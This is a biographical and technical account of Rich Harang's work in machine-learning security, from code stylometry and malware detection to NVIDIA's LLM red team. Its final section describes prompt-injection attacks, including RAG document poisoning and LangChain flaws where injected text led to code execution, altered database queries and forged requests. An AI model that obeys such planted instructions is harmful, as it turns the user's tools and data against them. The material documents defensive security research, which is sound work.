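# Rich Harang's career in machine-learning security, from the US Army Research Laboratory to NVIDIA

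## From statistics to Army network-security research, 2010–2016

Richard E. Harang, who usually goes by Rich, is a statistician who works on machine learning in computer security. His work covers both how defenders can use machine learning to catch attackers and how attackers can turn it against the people who rely on it. He is now a security architect at the chip company NVIDIA. His career began at the US Army Research Laboratory, which does the Army's fundamental and early applied research. The posts and dates below come from his own résumé.

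| Dates | Employer | Post |
|---|---|---|
| September 2011 – August 2014 | ICF International | Research fellow, contractor to the Army Research Laboratory |
| August 2014 – November 2016 | US Army Research Laboratory | Team lead |
| November 2016 – April 2021 | Invincea, then Sophos | Research director, data science |
| April 2021 – August 2022 | Duo Security | Senior technical leader |
| August 2022 – present | NVIDIA | Principal AI/ML security architect |

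Harang received his doctorate in statistics and applied probability from the University of California, Santa Barbara, in 2010. *Rich Harang* (2024), a speaker biography from the Black Hat security conference, gives the same year. It is less clear when his security work began. On his website's "about" page, Harang dates it from 2010 and names ICF, a consulting firm, as his first employer in the field, but his résumé lists the ICF job as starting in September 2011. He does not explain the difference on either page, but he may be counting from his doctorate.

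At ICF he worked for the laboratory's Network Sciences Division on the theory and practice of applying machine learning to network security. In August 2014 he joined the laboratory itself, where he led a team of contractors and federal employees in basic research. By his own account, he also established deep learning in the division. He presented some of his ICF work at a classified level, so the public papers don't cover all of it.

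Alexander Kott, who ran the division, summarized its research in the December 2016 issue of a journal from CSIAC, a Defense Department information centre. The scientists worked close to analysts who defended the networks of hundreds of customers, and Kott cites Harang on several problems that arose from this work. One was detecting attacks on mobile devices with little computing power. Another, which Harang studied with Peter Mell, was bounding how far an outside attack could have spread, so that defenders know where to start recovery.

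Much of this research depends on classifiers, machine-learning models that assign inputs to categories such as malicious or benign. An algorithm derives a classifier's rules from training data, a collection of examples whose correct categories are already known. The important measure is how well the classifier then handles new examples. A false positive occurs when a detector flags something harmless, which wastes an analyst's time, or someone innocent, who then comes under suspicion. An adversarial example is an input that somebody has deliberately altered so that the model gets it wrong.

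### Identifying programmers by their code

Harang's most substantial papers from the Army years concern code stylometry, which identifies who wrote a program from habits visible in the code. Investigators could use it to trace the author of an attack, and repressive governments to unmask whoever wrote a tool for evading censorship. Caliskan-Islam, Harang and colleagues showed in *De-anonymizing Programmers via Code Stylometry* (2015) that it works on a much larger scale than anyone had managed before. Harang was the second of seven authors. The others included the lead author, Aylin Caliskan-Islam, and Rachel Greenstadt, both at Drexel University, and Arvind Narayanan at Princeton.

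The method begins by turning a source file into numbers, which the researchers call features. Some describe the text itself, such as how often each word occurs, how long the lines are, and whether the programmer indents with tabs or spaces. A formatting tool can erase many of these, so the researchers also ran each file through a parser, a program that works out the code's grammar and represents it as an abstract syntax tree. An "if" statement is a node in this tree, with its condition and the instructions that depend on it branching off below. The researchers counted the nodes of each kind, measured their depth, and recorded which kinds were directly connected. These features can show a programmer's preference for deeply nested code regardless of how the variables are named.

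For 250 programmers this produced about 120,000 features, far too many, since a rare word can single out one author by pure chance. The team kept only those with a positive information gain:

IG(A, Mᵢ) = H(A) − H(A | Mᵢ)

Here A is the author, Mᵢ is the i-th feature and H is entropy, a measure of uncertainty. The gain is how much uncertainty about the author falls once that feature's value is known. Only 928 features passed. Of these, 44% came from the syntax trees, 1% from layout and the rest from words and similar counts.

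The classifier was a random forest of 300 decision trees. Each tree was trained on its own random resample of the training files and considered only a small random subset of features at each split. Given an anonymous file, each tree voted for an author, and the classifier chose the author with the most votes. That author's share of the votes also indicated the classifier's confidence.

If one programmer writes user interfaces and another writes network code, a classifier may learn to distinguish the tasks instead of the people. The team therefore used solutions from Google Code Jam, a contest in which everybody solves the same problems. They trained the classifier on eight solutions per person, about 70 lines each, and tested it on a ninth problem outside the training data. With 250 candidates, it identified the right author 95% of the time. With 1,600 candidates, the paper reports 94% accuracy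 in the abstract and 92.83% in the table comparing it with earlier work. The largest previous experiment in that table had 46 programmers and 67.2% accuracy.

The syntax-tree features contributed the most to accuracy. In a test with 62 programmers, accuracy was 97.67% with every feature, 96.06% with the syntactic ones alone and 88.89% without them. This also explains why a commercial obfuscator, which renamed variables and removed spaces and comments, made almost no difference. A more drastic tool, Tigress, rewrites functions as bytecode with an interpreter to run it. It cut accuracy among 20 programmers from 95.91% to 67.22%, but the resulting code ran nine times slower and nobody could have maintained it.

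These are closed-world results, which assume that the true author is among the suspects. That is not always true in real disputes. To test a plagiarism case, the team trained the classifier to separate one accused programmer from a pool of others. It correctly identified all of the accused programmer's own files, but it also attributed to the accused about 18% of the files of an outsider who was absent from the training data, a serious kind of false positive. Caliskan-Islam and colleagues also say that they did not study forensic cases directly, that contest code has single authors and no house style, and that a programmer could fool the classifier by adding elements of someone else's style to a file.

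They ended by asking whether coding style survives compilation, the translation of source code into the machine instructions that a computer runs. This matters because malware usually turns up only in compiled form. Compilation removes comments, layout and most names, and an optimising compiler rearranges what is left. In *When Coding Style Survives Compilation*, Caliskan (previously Caliskan-Islam), Yamaguchi and colleagues (2015) found that much of a programmer's style still survives. The project dates from Harang's Army years, and the 2015 draft lists him at the laboratory. The figures below come from the final version, which appeared at the NDSS security symposium in February 2018, after he had left.

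Style can survive compilation because a compiler has to preserve what a program does, and the programmer chooses much of that, including the types of variable, the way the program reads and writes files, and the order and nesting of operations. The same compiler with the same settings also turns the same habits into similar machine code each time, so traces of style can persist without resembling the original code. The researchers tested this by translating compiled programs back into approximate source code and comparing its features with those of the true source. The average similarity was only 0.35, on a scale where 1 means identical, but it rose to 0.81 when they trained a model to predict the original features from the recovered ones, which showed that the information was still there in another form.

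To extract features, the team used two disassemblers, which list a program's machine instructions, and a decompiler, which reconstructs something like source code, so they could again use syntax trees. This produced 705,000 features for 100 programmers. A classifier using all of them was right only a little over 30% of the time. Filtering the features by information gain raised accuracy to 90%, and removing redundant ones raised it to 96% with 53 features. With 600 programmers, accuracy was 83%, compared with 0.17% for random guessing.

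Accuracy for 100 programmers fell to 89% with the strongest compiler optimisation and to 88% with a basic obfuscator, though in the obfuscator test the researchers also trained the classifier on obfuscated code. Removing the symbol table, which holds the names of functions, cut accuracy by 24%. Caliskan and colleagues describe the losses from all such measures as modest, though the loss from removing the symbol table seems larger than that.

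The evidence from outside the contest is weaker. Accuracy was 65% for 50 programmers on the code-sharing site GitHub. In a case study of a leaked hacker forum, the classifier matched three members to their programs and correctly rejected a fourth as unknown, but there were only thirteen programs in the set. The method also assumes that the analyst knows the compiler and its settings, that one person wrote the program, and that nobody has heavily disguised it. Malware authors routinely disguise their programs this way, and the team concedes that stylistic analysis is "unlikely to provide a 'smoking gun'" in such cases.

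A third project dealt with code written by several people, as most professional code is. Edwin Dauber of Drexel, who had also worked on the compiled-code paper, was the lead author, and Caliskan and Greenstadt joined again. In *Git Blame Who?*, Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues (2017) split shared files from GitHub with "git blame", a command that names the last person to change each line. The pieces averaged 4.9 lines, and more than half of those in a closely examined sample were a single line.

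With 106 candidates the classifier attributed single fragments correctly 73% of the time. But fragments from one account share an author, even if nobody knows who it is, and that permits a simple statistical step. If h(xⱼ) is the set of probabilities that the classifier assigns to the suspects for fragment xⱼ, the analyst averages over all n fragments:

H = (1/n) Σ h(xⱼ)

Mistakes tend to cancel out because they are spread across many wrong suspects, while support for the right one accumulates. Two fragments were enough for 95% accuracy, and fifteen were enough for 99%.

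The method was still weakest on code by unknown authors. In a test that the team deliberately loaded with fragments by outsiders, only 61% of accepted attributions were correct, even at the confidence threshold that scored best for keeping correct attributions. Git blame is also an imperfect guide to authorship, because the last person to change a line may not have written it.

Harang was at Invincea by the time of the 2017 preprint. The 2018 entry on his résumé was a conference poster, *Git Blame Who?* (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2018), which lists him at Sophos. The full paper came out a year later under the same title (Dauber, Caliskan and colleagues, 2019), with additional authors from the Army laboratory and ICF. It reported lower accuracy, about 50% or 60% for single fragments among 104 programmers, depending on whether one averages by fragment or by author. These later figures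 are the ones to quote, and the full paper still found a gain from grouping fragments.

Others have since studied how to hide who wrote a piece of code. In *I still know it's you! On Challenges in Anonymizing Source Code* (2022), Horlboge, Quiring and colleagues, including Konrad Rieck from the compiled-code paper, proved that no general procedure can rewrite a program so that it is impossible to attribute it to any one of k authors, so they measured partial protection instead. *Leveraging Large Language Models to Obscure Code Stylometry* (2026) examines the use of language models to disguise coding style, and still treats the two Caliskan papers as the foundation of the field.

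### Fooling a network that reads words

Stylometry raised the problem of people disguising their input to a classifier. Harang studied this problem from the attacker's side with Nicolas Papernot and Patrick McDaniel of Pennsylvania State University and Ananthram Swami of the Army laboratory. *Crafting Adversarial Input Sequences for Recurrent Neural Networks* (Papernot et al., 2016) set out to extend adversarial examples from images to sequences such as sentences. Harang was the fourth author. The Army funded the work through a research alliance that Penn State led.

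In general terms, the attacker has an input x that a model f classifies correctly and looks for the smallest change z that alters the answer:

minimise ‖z‖ subject to f(x + z) ≠ f(x)

This is fairly easy with images, because a picture is already a list of numbers and an attacker can brighten a pixel by an amount too small to see. Words can't be changed by such small amounts. The network in this study had a dictionary of 10,000 words and represented each one as a point with 128 coordinates. An attacker can calculate the best direction in which to nudge a point, but the new point will almost never match a word.

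Recurrent networks read a sequence one step at a time and carry a memory forward, so their calculation contains a loop. The usual calculus for tracing an output to its inputs does not apply directly to a loop, so the researchers treated the network as a long chain with one copy for each step. They could then compute the Jacobian, a table of the derivatives ∂yⱼ/∂xᵢ, which measure how strongly each input step i affects each output j.

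The attack then picks a word in the text and uses the Jacobian to find which way each of the word's 128 coordinates should move to weaken the current classification. It replaces that word with the dictionary word whose position best matches those directions, and repeats this with more words until the classification flips.

The target was a network that classified film reviews as positive or negative. Changing an average of 9.18 words in reviews of about 71 words made it misclassify all 2,000 reviews. In one case, replacing "I" with "Excellent" was enough to make it classify "I wouldn't rent this one even on dollar rental night" as positive.

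That example also shows that the attack was far from subtle, since no human reader would take the altered sentence for normal English. Papernot and colleagues left grammar to future work. The 100% figure applies only to the reviews on which the network had trained, all of which it had classified correctly before the attack. The network classified only 78.21% of unseen reviews correctly even without an attack, and the paper gives no attack figure for those. The attacker also had full access to the network's internal values, which an outsider would rarely have. Still, the experiment does establish that a limited vocabulary doesn't protect a network by itself.

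### Intrusion reports that come in bursts

With Kott, Harang studied intrusion detection, the monitoring of network traffic or computers for signs of an attack. Other researchers had used bursts of traffic as a clue that an attack was under way. In *Burstiness of Intrusion Detection Process* (2017), Harang and Kott instead studied the timing of the detections themselves, and noted that there was very little earlier work on it.

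Their data came from a company that monitors other organisations' networks. Its analysts confirm each infection and report it as soon as they can, so the reports form a series of dated events. Iriarte (2017) describes the analysis in *Researchers discover burstiness and strong memory combination in cyber intrusions*. The two men first asked whether the reports followed a Poisson process, the standard model of events that occur independently at a steady average rate. For at least some of the organisations, they clearly did not. Reports clustered much more than expected by chance, and the series had strong memory, meaning that the length of one gap between reports helps predict the next. In that respect, the timing of the reports was more like that of earthquakes than that of people's emails.

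Harang and Kott proposed that reports cluster more because of how analysts learn to recognise malware than because of how attackers behave. In their account, knowledge about a new piece of malware builds up slowly until it crosses a threshold and becomes usable. Analysts can then recognise a batch of infections already in the network, and they report them in quick succession. If they are right, a burst of reports does not necessarily mean that attacks have suddenly increased. The researchers also built a model of the process, which managers could use to estimate how much an analyst team's workload will vary and how much spare capacity to arrange.

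The threshold remains a hypothesis, since the timing of reports cannot show what the analysts knew and when. The bursts were clearest in the largest datasets and weaker in some others, and Harang and Kott do not claim that they occur on every network. They suggest that burstier reporting probably goes with a larger share of sophisticated, hard-to-detect intrusions, so it might one day be used to gauge the threat a network faces.

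## Malware detection at Invincea and Sophos, then login security at Duo, 2016–2022

In November 2016 Harang left the Army laboratory for Invincea, a security company that used neural networks to detect malware. He was the third data scientist it hired. On 8 February 2017 the British security company Sophos announced that it was buying Invincea, and the acquisition brought Harang to Sophos. The price was $100 million in cash and up to $20 million more depending on revenue, according to eWeek's *Security Vendor Invincea Acquired by Sophos in $120M Deal*.

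Sophos wanted Invincea's neural networks for its own products. Traditional antivirus software relies on signatures, patterns that analysts write to match a particular piece of malware. Signatures produce few false positives, but analysts can't write one until the malware has appeared. Invincea's networks detected characteristics that new malware shares with old, so they could catch some programs that no analyst had examined.

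According to his résumé, Harang helped build the Windows malware model into Sophos's systems, and the data science team grew from 3 to 18 people. He also led the development of seven more models for customers, which ran on over 100 million devices. He managed three to five data scientists, who worked on network traffic, web pages, email and attempts to fool the company's own detectors. He lists 11 patents from these years. Most of these résumé figures describe what the team achieved together.

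Harang's closest co-authors were Ethan Rudd and Felipe Ducau. He also wrote papers with Joshua Saxe, later Sophos's chief scientist, on detecting malicious web pages and email attachments. According to Sophos (2021), Harang worked with Saxe, Konstantin Berlin and Tamas Voros on a network that estimated the risk of unfamiliar internet addresses from addresses already known to be malicious or harmless.

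### Judging a program without running it

Much of the team's published research concerned PE files, the standard format of Windows programs. A static detector examines a file without running it, so it can stop malware before the malware runs. As Anderson and Roth explain in *EMBER* (2018), a PE file begins with headers that record details such as the type of processor it needs, followed by sections of code and data. It also lists the Windows functions it uses.

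Software turns each file into features, such as its size, how random its bytes look, which functions it imports and what text it contains. Some programs import a few functions and others hundreds, but a classifier needs a list of fixed length. The software therefore uses a hash function to assign each function name to one of a fixed number of slots. Harang's team described each file with 1,024 numbers, using a method that Saxe and Berlin had published in 2015.

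The training files also need labels, and nobody can inspect millions of programs by hand. In *ALOHA* (2019), Rudd, Ducau, Harang and colleagues instead combined the results of many antivirus scanners. They labelled a file benign if at most one scanner flagged it and malicious if at least five did. Scanners often misclassify new malware, so researchers tend to use slightly older files, which gives vendors time to correct their mistakes.

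The trained model gives each new file a score between 0 and 1, and the operator chooses a threshold above which the software raises an alarm. A higher threshold means fewer false positives but more missed malware.

An example shows why operators need very low false-positive rates. Suppose a company scans 8 million harmless files and 100,000 malicious ones, and its detector catches 95% of the malware with a false-positive rate of 1%. It will correctly flag 95,000 files and wrongly flag 80,000, so nearly half of the alarms are false. A rate of 0.1% still means 8,000 false alarms, and 0.001% means 80. *Leveraging Uncertainty for Improved Static Malware Detection Under Extreme False Positive Constraints* (2021), by Nguyen, Raff and colleagues, cites the 80-to-1 ratio used in this example and puts the acceptable rate for a commercial product at 0.1% at most, and preferably no more than 0.001%.

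### How quickly detectors go out of date

A malware detector gets worse over time because malware changes. In *Measuring the speed of the Red Queen's Race* (2018), presented at Black Hat, Harang and Ducau used this decline to estimate how fast malware was changing. The title refers to the Lewis Carroll character who has to keep running to stay in the same place.

They collected 3 million PE files for each month from January 2017 to April 2018, about 70% of them harmless, and assigned every file to the month it first appeared. They trained a separate network on each month's files and ran it on the files from every later month.

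An ordinary network would not have worked, because it can give a confident answer about something completely unlike its training data. If it has learned only cats and dogs, it will still label a whale as one or the other. Harang and Ducau used a design by Navid Kardan and Kenneth Stanley that gives each category several competing outputs. In training, each of the w outputs for the correct category has a target of 1/w. The outputs end up agreeing only on inputs close to the training data. The score for category k multiplies its outputs together and scales the result so that the maximum is 1:

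Pₖ = wʷ × oₖ₁ × oₖ₂ × … × oₖw

The model's confidence is the sum of the scores for the two categories. For example, if a category has two outputs, values of 0.5 and 0.5 give it a score of 4 × 0.5 × 0.5 = 1, while 0.9 and 0.1 give it 4 × 0.9 × 0.1 = 0.36.

Each quarter, the share of files with confidence of 0.1 or less rose by about one percentage point, while the share with confidence of at least 0.9 fell by about four points. Harang and Ducau interpreted the rise as the rate at which new malware arrived and the fall as the rate at which familiar malware disappeared, which would mean that most of the change came from old malware being retired.

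These estimates are rough, and Harang and Ducau warned of "large error bars" in their slides. Low confidence can also mean that a file is near the boundary between malicious and harmless, and harmless software changes over time too. The two men did not measure how closely falling confidence matched falling accuracy, leaving that for later work.

The January 2017 model had no WannaCry ransomware in its training data, yet its confidence was high on 56% of the WannaCry files that appeared later, and it detected over 99.9% of those. WannaCry probably had a lot in common with earlier ransomware. For another family, HWorld, the model's confidence was high on under 3% of the files, and it detected 94.3% of those. So an old model can still be useful on the files where its confidence is high, and analysts can concentrate on the others.

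Harang and Ducau also measured how far nine common malware families moved from their January 2017 versions, using the distance between their features. Only one, the Ramnit-A worm, showed possible signs of steady drift. They concluded that techniques for evading machine-learning detectors did not seem widespread in 2017, although Harang's Army work on adversarial examples had shown that such evasion was possible.

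### Learning more from the scanners

Pooling the scanners' verdicts into one label discards information. If five scanners flag one file and fifty flag another, both are labeled "malicious". ALOHA added the discarded information back into training. Rudd, Ducau and Harang were equal lead contributors to the paper.

The network had to predict three extra things about each file: how many scanners had flagged it, what nine particular scanners had decided, and which of 11 tags applied, such as ransomware or spyware. The researchers derived the tags from the names that vendors gave the malware. Training then minimised a combined error:

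L = L_malware + 0.1 × (L_count + L_scanners + L_tags)

The first term is the error on the main question of whether the file is malicious. Each extra question carries a tenth of the weight, and the developers can remove the extra outputs before releasing the detector. The customer's computer doesn't need the scanner reports.

The team trained the network on about 8.8 million files and tested it on 7.4 million newer ones. They left a month between the two sets to imitate a detector due for its monthly update. At a false-positive rate of 0.1%, the extra targets raised the share of malware caught from 86.4% to 92.2%. At 0.001%, they raised it from 42.7% to 73.5%. At 1%, they made little difference, since the network already caught 96.5% without them.

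The researchers tested whether any additional task would help just by constraining the network. They gave it useless extra targets, including a random label and a second copy of the main label. None improved detection, which suggests that the scanner reports contained useful information.

The largest gain, at a false-positive rate of 0.001%, is the least certain because that rate allows only 16 false positives among the test set's 1.6 million harmless files. Nguyen and colleagues advise against relying on results where the size of the test set multiplied by the false-positive rate is below 100, and here it is about 74. The gain at 0.1% is much more reliable. Scanners supplied both the extra targets and the correct answers, so part of the improvement may be in predicting the scanners' verdicts.

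### SOREL-20M, a public malware collection

The Sophos team could run experiments on this scale because it had a security company's data. Most academics did not, and companies usually tested their detectors on private collections, which made it almost impossible to compare results. Anderson and Roth had made a start with EMBER, which contained features from 1.1 million files. In *SOREL-20M* (2020), Harang and Rudd identified four problems with it:

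- It was much smaller than commercial training sets, which had tens or hundreds of millions of files.
- It was too easy, since a basic classifier already performed almost perfectly.
- It gave only one label per file, malicious or benign.
- It left out the files themselves, so researchers couldn't try extracting different features.

The size of the test set matters most at low false-positive rates. EMBER has 100,000 harmless test files, so a rate of 0.001% means one false positive. SOREL-20M has 2.8 million, so the same rate means 28.

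Sophos and ReversingLabs, a company that collects and analyses malware, released the dataset in December 2020. Sophos (2020) announced it as one of four projects meant to make security AI more open. Rudd had done the work at Sophos but had moved to FireEye by then. The paper credits him and Harang equally.

The collection contains 19.7 million PE files from January 2017 to April 2019. Harang and Rudd recommended dividing them by date, with about 12.7 million for training, 2.5 million for validation and 4.2 million for testing. This prevents a model from training on files newer than those it is tested on. Each file comes with EMBER-style features, a label that combines Sophos's judgement with outside sources, the number of scanners that flagged it, and the 11 tags used in ALOHA.

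The dataset also includes 9.9 million complete malware files, which Sophos disarmed by setting two header fields to zero. One identifies the type of processor and the other the part of Windows that the program runs under. Windows won't run a file without them, but the malicious code is still there. Harang and Rudd left out the harmless programs because sharing them might have infringed their owners' intellectual property.

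They supplied two baseline models for others to beat: a simplified version of the ALOHA network, and LightGBM, which combines many decision trees. Their paper shows the results only as curves, but Nguyen and colleagues later tested the released models. The table gives the share of malware each model caught when Nguyen and colleagues averaged five copies of it.

| Target false-positive rate | Neural network | LightGBM |
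|---|---|---|
| 1% | 97.8% | 80.6% |
| 0.1% | 94.4% | 52.6% |
| 0.01% | 90.2% | 23.0% |
| 0.001% | 80.2% | 9.9% |

LightGBM also overshot its first two targets, with actual rates of 1.2% and 0.15%. Sources disagree about this baseline's AUC, the probability that it scores a random malicious file above a random harmless one. Nguyen and colleagues found an average of 0.981 for LightGBM and 0.998 for the neural network, but Joyce, Zak and colleagues give 0.998 for LightGBM in *EMBER2024* (2025). The lower figure fits better with Harang and Rudd's remark that LightGBM performed worse than the network.

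Nguyen and colleagues also found a flaw in the usual way of testing detectors. Researchers chose the threshold using the test files, which a company can't do with files it hasn't received yet. Choosing it on separate validation files could change the measured detection rate by over 30%. The error was smallest for SOREL-20M's neural network, partly because the dataset was so large, which supports Harang and Rudd's argument for a large dataset.

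### Should anyone publish malware?

Anderson and Roth had decided against releasing any files with EMBER. Copyright often protects harmless programs, and the services that supply researchers with malware may forbid sharing it. Anderson and Roth also worried about promoting a large malware collection to people who didn't know how to handle it safely.

Sophos AI's *Sophos-ReversingLabs (SOREL) 20 Million sample malware dataset* (2020) answers the security objection by arguing that restoring the files would take "knowledge, skill, and time" and that attackers had easier ways to get malware. Because the samples were old, the team also expected antivirus products to recognise most of them and the servers that once controlled them to be offline. The team conceded that a skilled attacker might still learn from the files or reuse parts of them.

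This case is reasonable, but much of it rests on what Sophos expected to happen. Changing two header fields mainly prevents accidents, so the stronger argument is that the release gave attackers little they couldn't already get. The benefit may also have been smaller than Sophos hoped. According to *Binary-30K* (2025), most studies that use SOREL-20M use only the extracted features, not the malware itself.

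Other researchers have been more cautious about sharing malware. *Drift-Aware Explainable Prioritization for Windows PE Malware Forensic Triage* (2026) notes that the makers of BODMAS, a smaller collection, share malware only on request and forbid recipients to pass it on. *MALET & Katalina* (2026) describes a macOS collection that omits malware files for legal and ethical reasons, so nobody can use it directly to test a detector that works on a file's raw bytes.

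SOREL-20M is still in use, but its age is a growing problem. Vieira, Vitorino and colleagues (2026), in *Machine Learning Transferability for Malware Detection*, trained detectors on other collections and used SOREL-20M's test files to measure how well the detectors transferred. *Clustering Malware at Scale* (2025) left it out, mainly because its malware isn't labeled by family. *A First Look at System One Decision Models for Malware Detection* (2026) warns that recent models may have trained on public reports about the malware families in the collection, which would make the test too easy.

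EMBER2024 has largely replaced SOREL-20M for current malware. Joyce and colleagues gathered 3.2 million files from September 2023 to December 2024, covering Android, Linux and PDF files as well as Windows programs, and added family labels. They used the same LightGBM settings as Harang and Rudd. They included 6,315 malicious files that every scanner had missed at first, and their baseline models did badly on these. They could not release the files themselves. In 2025 they still described SOREL-20M as the largest dataset with both malicious and benign labels.

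### Duo Security

Harang left Sophos in April 2021 for Duo Security, a Cisco company that checks people's identities when they log in. Little is public about his sixteen months there, and his résumé lists no papers or talks from that period. He and Rudd did present SOREL-20M at a conference in November 2021, but as former Sophos employees.

According to the résumé, he managed the group whose research on algorithms helped Duo secure over 20 million login events a day. The group studied anomaly detection, which looks for events that don't fit the usual pattern, such as a login at a strange hour from an unfamiliar place. At that volume, false positives are again a serious problem, because each one may lock out or inconvenience a real user. The group also studied weak supervision, or learning from incomplete or unreliable labels, such as the scanner verdicts at Sophos.

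He also led security reviews of machine-learning systems and their data-collection pipelines. The reviews covered privacy and ways an attacker might target login checks that depended on machine learning.

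## Testing LLM applications at NVIDIA, 2022–2024

Harang joined NVIDIA in August 2022, a few months before ChatGPT made large language models (LLMs) widely known. Companies were soon connecting these models, which are trained to predict text, to their documents, databases and software. Harang's main task at NVIDIA was to secure products that contained machine learning, whereas at Sophos and Duo he had mostly built machine learning into security products.

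As a principal security architect, Harang worked with both NVIDIA's product security group and its AI red team, which attacks the company's own AI systems to find weaknesses before others do. In his Black Hat conference talk *Practical LLM Security* (Harang, 2024), he put the two groups on one slide headed "One team", with twelve names including his own. According to the slides, he had by then helped test and secure dozens of LLM systems.

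Nothing indicates that Harang founded or led the red team. Will Pearce, who had led a red team at Microsoft, was already a member in 2022, when he gave the talk *Data Scientists Go To Jupyter* (Pearce, 2022). The biography *Will Pearce* from SANS, a security training company, calls him NVIDIA's AI red team lead, while NVIDIA's *Will Pearce* calls him a senior security researcher. The team's public introduction, *Introduction to the NVIDIA AI Red Team* (2023), by Pearce and Joseph Lucas, names no founder or leader. Pearce is therefore the most likely early leader, but it is unclear who started the team.

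The team brought together data scientists and security testers who broke into systems for a living. According to NVIDIA, the testers became co-authors of academic papers, while the data scientists were credited with CVEs, entries in the public catalogue of known software vulnerabilities. Harang was soon credited with some CVEs as well.

### How a planted document changes someone else's answer

An LLM writes one token (a word or part of a word) at a time. The model assigns a probability to every possible next token, and software picks one at random according to those probabilities, adds it to the text and runs the model again. The developer's instructions, the user's question and any supporting documents all enter the model as one stream of text, with no firm barrier between the instructions and the material to work on.

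Prompt injection, which is text that makes an LLM follow an attacker's instructions, exploits this. Harang gave a harmless example in which a model was asked to translate a sentence into German, but the sentence was an instruction to skip the translation and give a square root instead. The model could translate the sentence, answer it, or do both.

Prompt injection is indirect when the text arrives in content that the model retrieves, not from the user. This is a particular risk with retrieval-augmented generation (RAG), which fetches documents at the time of a query and adds them to the LLM's input. An attack might go like this:

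1. An attacker puts a document containing hidden instructions into a store that the application searches.
2. Another user asks a question. The application turns it into a list of numbers that represents its meaning and looks for documents with similar numbers.
3. The attacker's document is a close match, so the application adds its text to the question.
4. The LLM processes both together and may follow the attacker's instructions, which changes the other user's answer.

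The damage can spread further if the application can call tools, which are pieces of software that do things like query a database or run code. The LLM's output becomes the tool's input, so whoever controls the output may also control the tool.

Harang's slides describe a real case in which an attacker could silently share a Google document with a chosen person, and the document could then corrupt that person's search results without being opened. Harang advised limiting searches to trusted sources, such as documents owned by the user or their organisation, and linking to the sources so that users can check answers.

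### The LangChain flaws

The red team's first well-known findings concerned LangChain, an open-source library for building LLM applications. NVIDIA's *Securing LLM Systems Against Prompt Injection* describes flaws in three LangChain components. Each used an LLM to turn a user's request into a command for other software, then ran the command without checking it properly.

| Component | Intended use | What injected text could do | CVE | Record published |
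|---|---|---|---|---|
| llm_math | Solve maths problems by writing code | Run the attacker's code | CVE-2023-29374 | 5 April 2023 |
| SQLDatabaseChain | Answer questions from a database | Change the database query | CVE-2023-36189 | 6 July 2023 |
| APIChain | Fetch information from a web service | Make the server contact another address | CVE-2023-32786 | 20 October 2023 |

The llm_math flaw was the most serious because it allowed remote code execution, which means an attacker could run commands on someone else's machine. It scored 9.8 out of 10 for severity. The APIChain flaw was a server-side request forgery, which is dangerous because a company's server can often reach internal systems that an outsider can't.

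Several people found the llm_math flaw independently. Someone outside NVIDIA reported it publicly on 30 January 2023, and two more reports followed in February. LangChain had not fixed it by the end of March, so NVIDIA requested a CVE identifier. MITRE's official record, *CVE-2023-29374* (2023), cites a tweet by Harang alongside the earlier reports. Consumer Reports' *Who's Verifying the Verifier* describes an early repair as almost as bad as the original flaw, since attackers could still run system commands. NVIDIA says that version 0.0.141 stopped the particular attack its team had found.

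NVIDIA reported the other two flaws to LangChain on 20 April 2023. Harang shares credit for the database flaw. MITRE's *CVE-2023-36189* (2023) cites both his write-up and a separate report on GitHub. NVIDIA's post uses a different number, CVE-2023-32785, which the catalogue later withdrew as a duplicate, according to INCIBE's *CVE-2023-32785* (2023). The security company Snyk therefore has two entries for the flaw, one under each number. Snyk's *SQL Injection Affecting langchain package* (2023), under the withdrawn number, credits Harang. The other entry credits a GitHub user called asimjalis, whom Harang acknowledged in his 2024 slides.

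Harang's claim to individual credit is clearest for the APIChain flaw, for which GitLab's *CVE-2023-32786* (2023) cites no write-up but his. NVIDIA's post credits the discoveries to the red team as a whole.

On 31 July 2023 LangChain (2023) announced that it had moved every component with a CVE into a separate experimental package. It thanked Harang, three other people and "the entire Nvidia team". NVIDIA then published its findings with LangChain's approval, and said the affected components were no longer in the main library. That may have been too optimistic about APIChain, because the security company Miggo lists the main package as vulnerable until version 0.0.329, which restricted the web domains that APIChain could contact.

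The flaws affected only applications that used these components, which LangChain seems to have provided largely as examples, but the design was easy to copy. NVIDIA recommended giving each tool a short list of permitted actions and checking every value sent to it. More strictly, it also proposed that a tool should run with the lowest level of permission held by anyone whose text had entered the prompt. If the prompt includes an outsider's document, the tool may do only what that outsider could do, even if an administrator asked the question.

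NVIDIA's *Best Practices for Securing LLM-Enabled Applications*, from later that year, uses an email tool as an example. It suggests that the tool accept only a message number, an action such as "reply" or "forward", and the text of the email. The tool might forward messages only to people in the user's address book, and ask the user before doing anything sensitive.

### OWASP and the Black Hat training

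Harang also contributed to the first version of the OWASP Top 10 for LLM applications, a list of major security risks published in August 2023. OWASP is a non-profit organisation known for its lists of common software flaws. The only evidence for his role is his own résumé, which doesn't specify what he contributed. Many people worked on the list, so no particular entry can be attributed to him.

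He taught machine-learning security at Black Hat USA in 2023 and 2024 and at Black Hat Europe in December 2023. According to NVIDIA (2023), the first two-day course had over 20 interactive notebooks and 200 slides. Students practised copying models, recovering and corrupting training data, and fooling models with altered inputs, which Harang had studied for the Army. They then applied these attacks to LLMs. NVIDIA's *Discover How AI Is Revolutionizing Cybersecurity at Black Hat and DEF CON* names the hosts of the August 2024 course as Harang, his colleague Erick Galinkin, and Pearce, who by then ran his own security company, Dreadnode.

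### What the red team found in real applications

Harang gave his talk, subtitled "Takeaways From a Year in the Trenches", on 7 August 2024, the day after that course ended. He limited it to problems that the team had seen in deployed systems and changed some minor details for privacy. The talk is good evidence that these problems occur, but Harang did not say how common each one was, and he warned that RAG applications were over-represented because the team saw so many of them.

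Some of the leaks needed no attack. Companies wanted a single assistant that could search all their internal documents, but employees are bad at setting permissions. A confidential file that anyone could open might have gone unnoticed for years, until people found it with a good search tool. Harang recommended removing badly organised sources until someone had cleaned them up. He also suggested using the assistant to find files with the wrong permissions.

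Logging caused a less obvious leak. Harang gave the example of someone who keeps notes from job interviews on a work laptop and uses a cloud-hosted LLM to summarise them. The application puts long extracts from the notes into the prompt. If the LLM service logs prompts and responses, anyone with access to the logs can read the extracts and the summary, even without permission to read the original notes. The best solution is not to log this content. Harang advised companies that use someone else's model to put this requirement in the contract.

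He was also sceptical of guardrails, filters that block certain questions or answers. Suppose a company blocks all mention of a secret project. An employee who guesses wrong gets "I don't see any references", but one who guesses right gets a refusal, which confirms that the project exists. Harang thought guardrails were useful for moderating conversations with well-meaning users but weak as a security measure. A company that wants to keep a model from revealing something should not give the model access to it.

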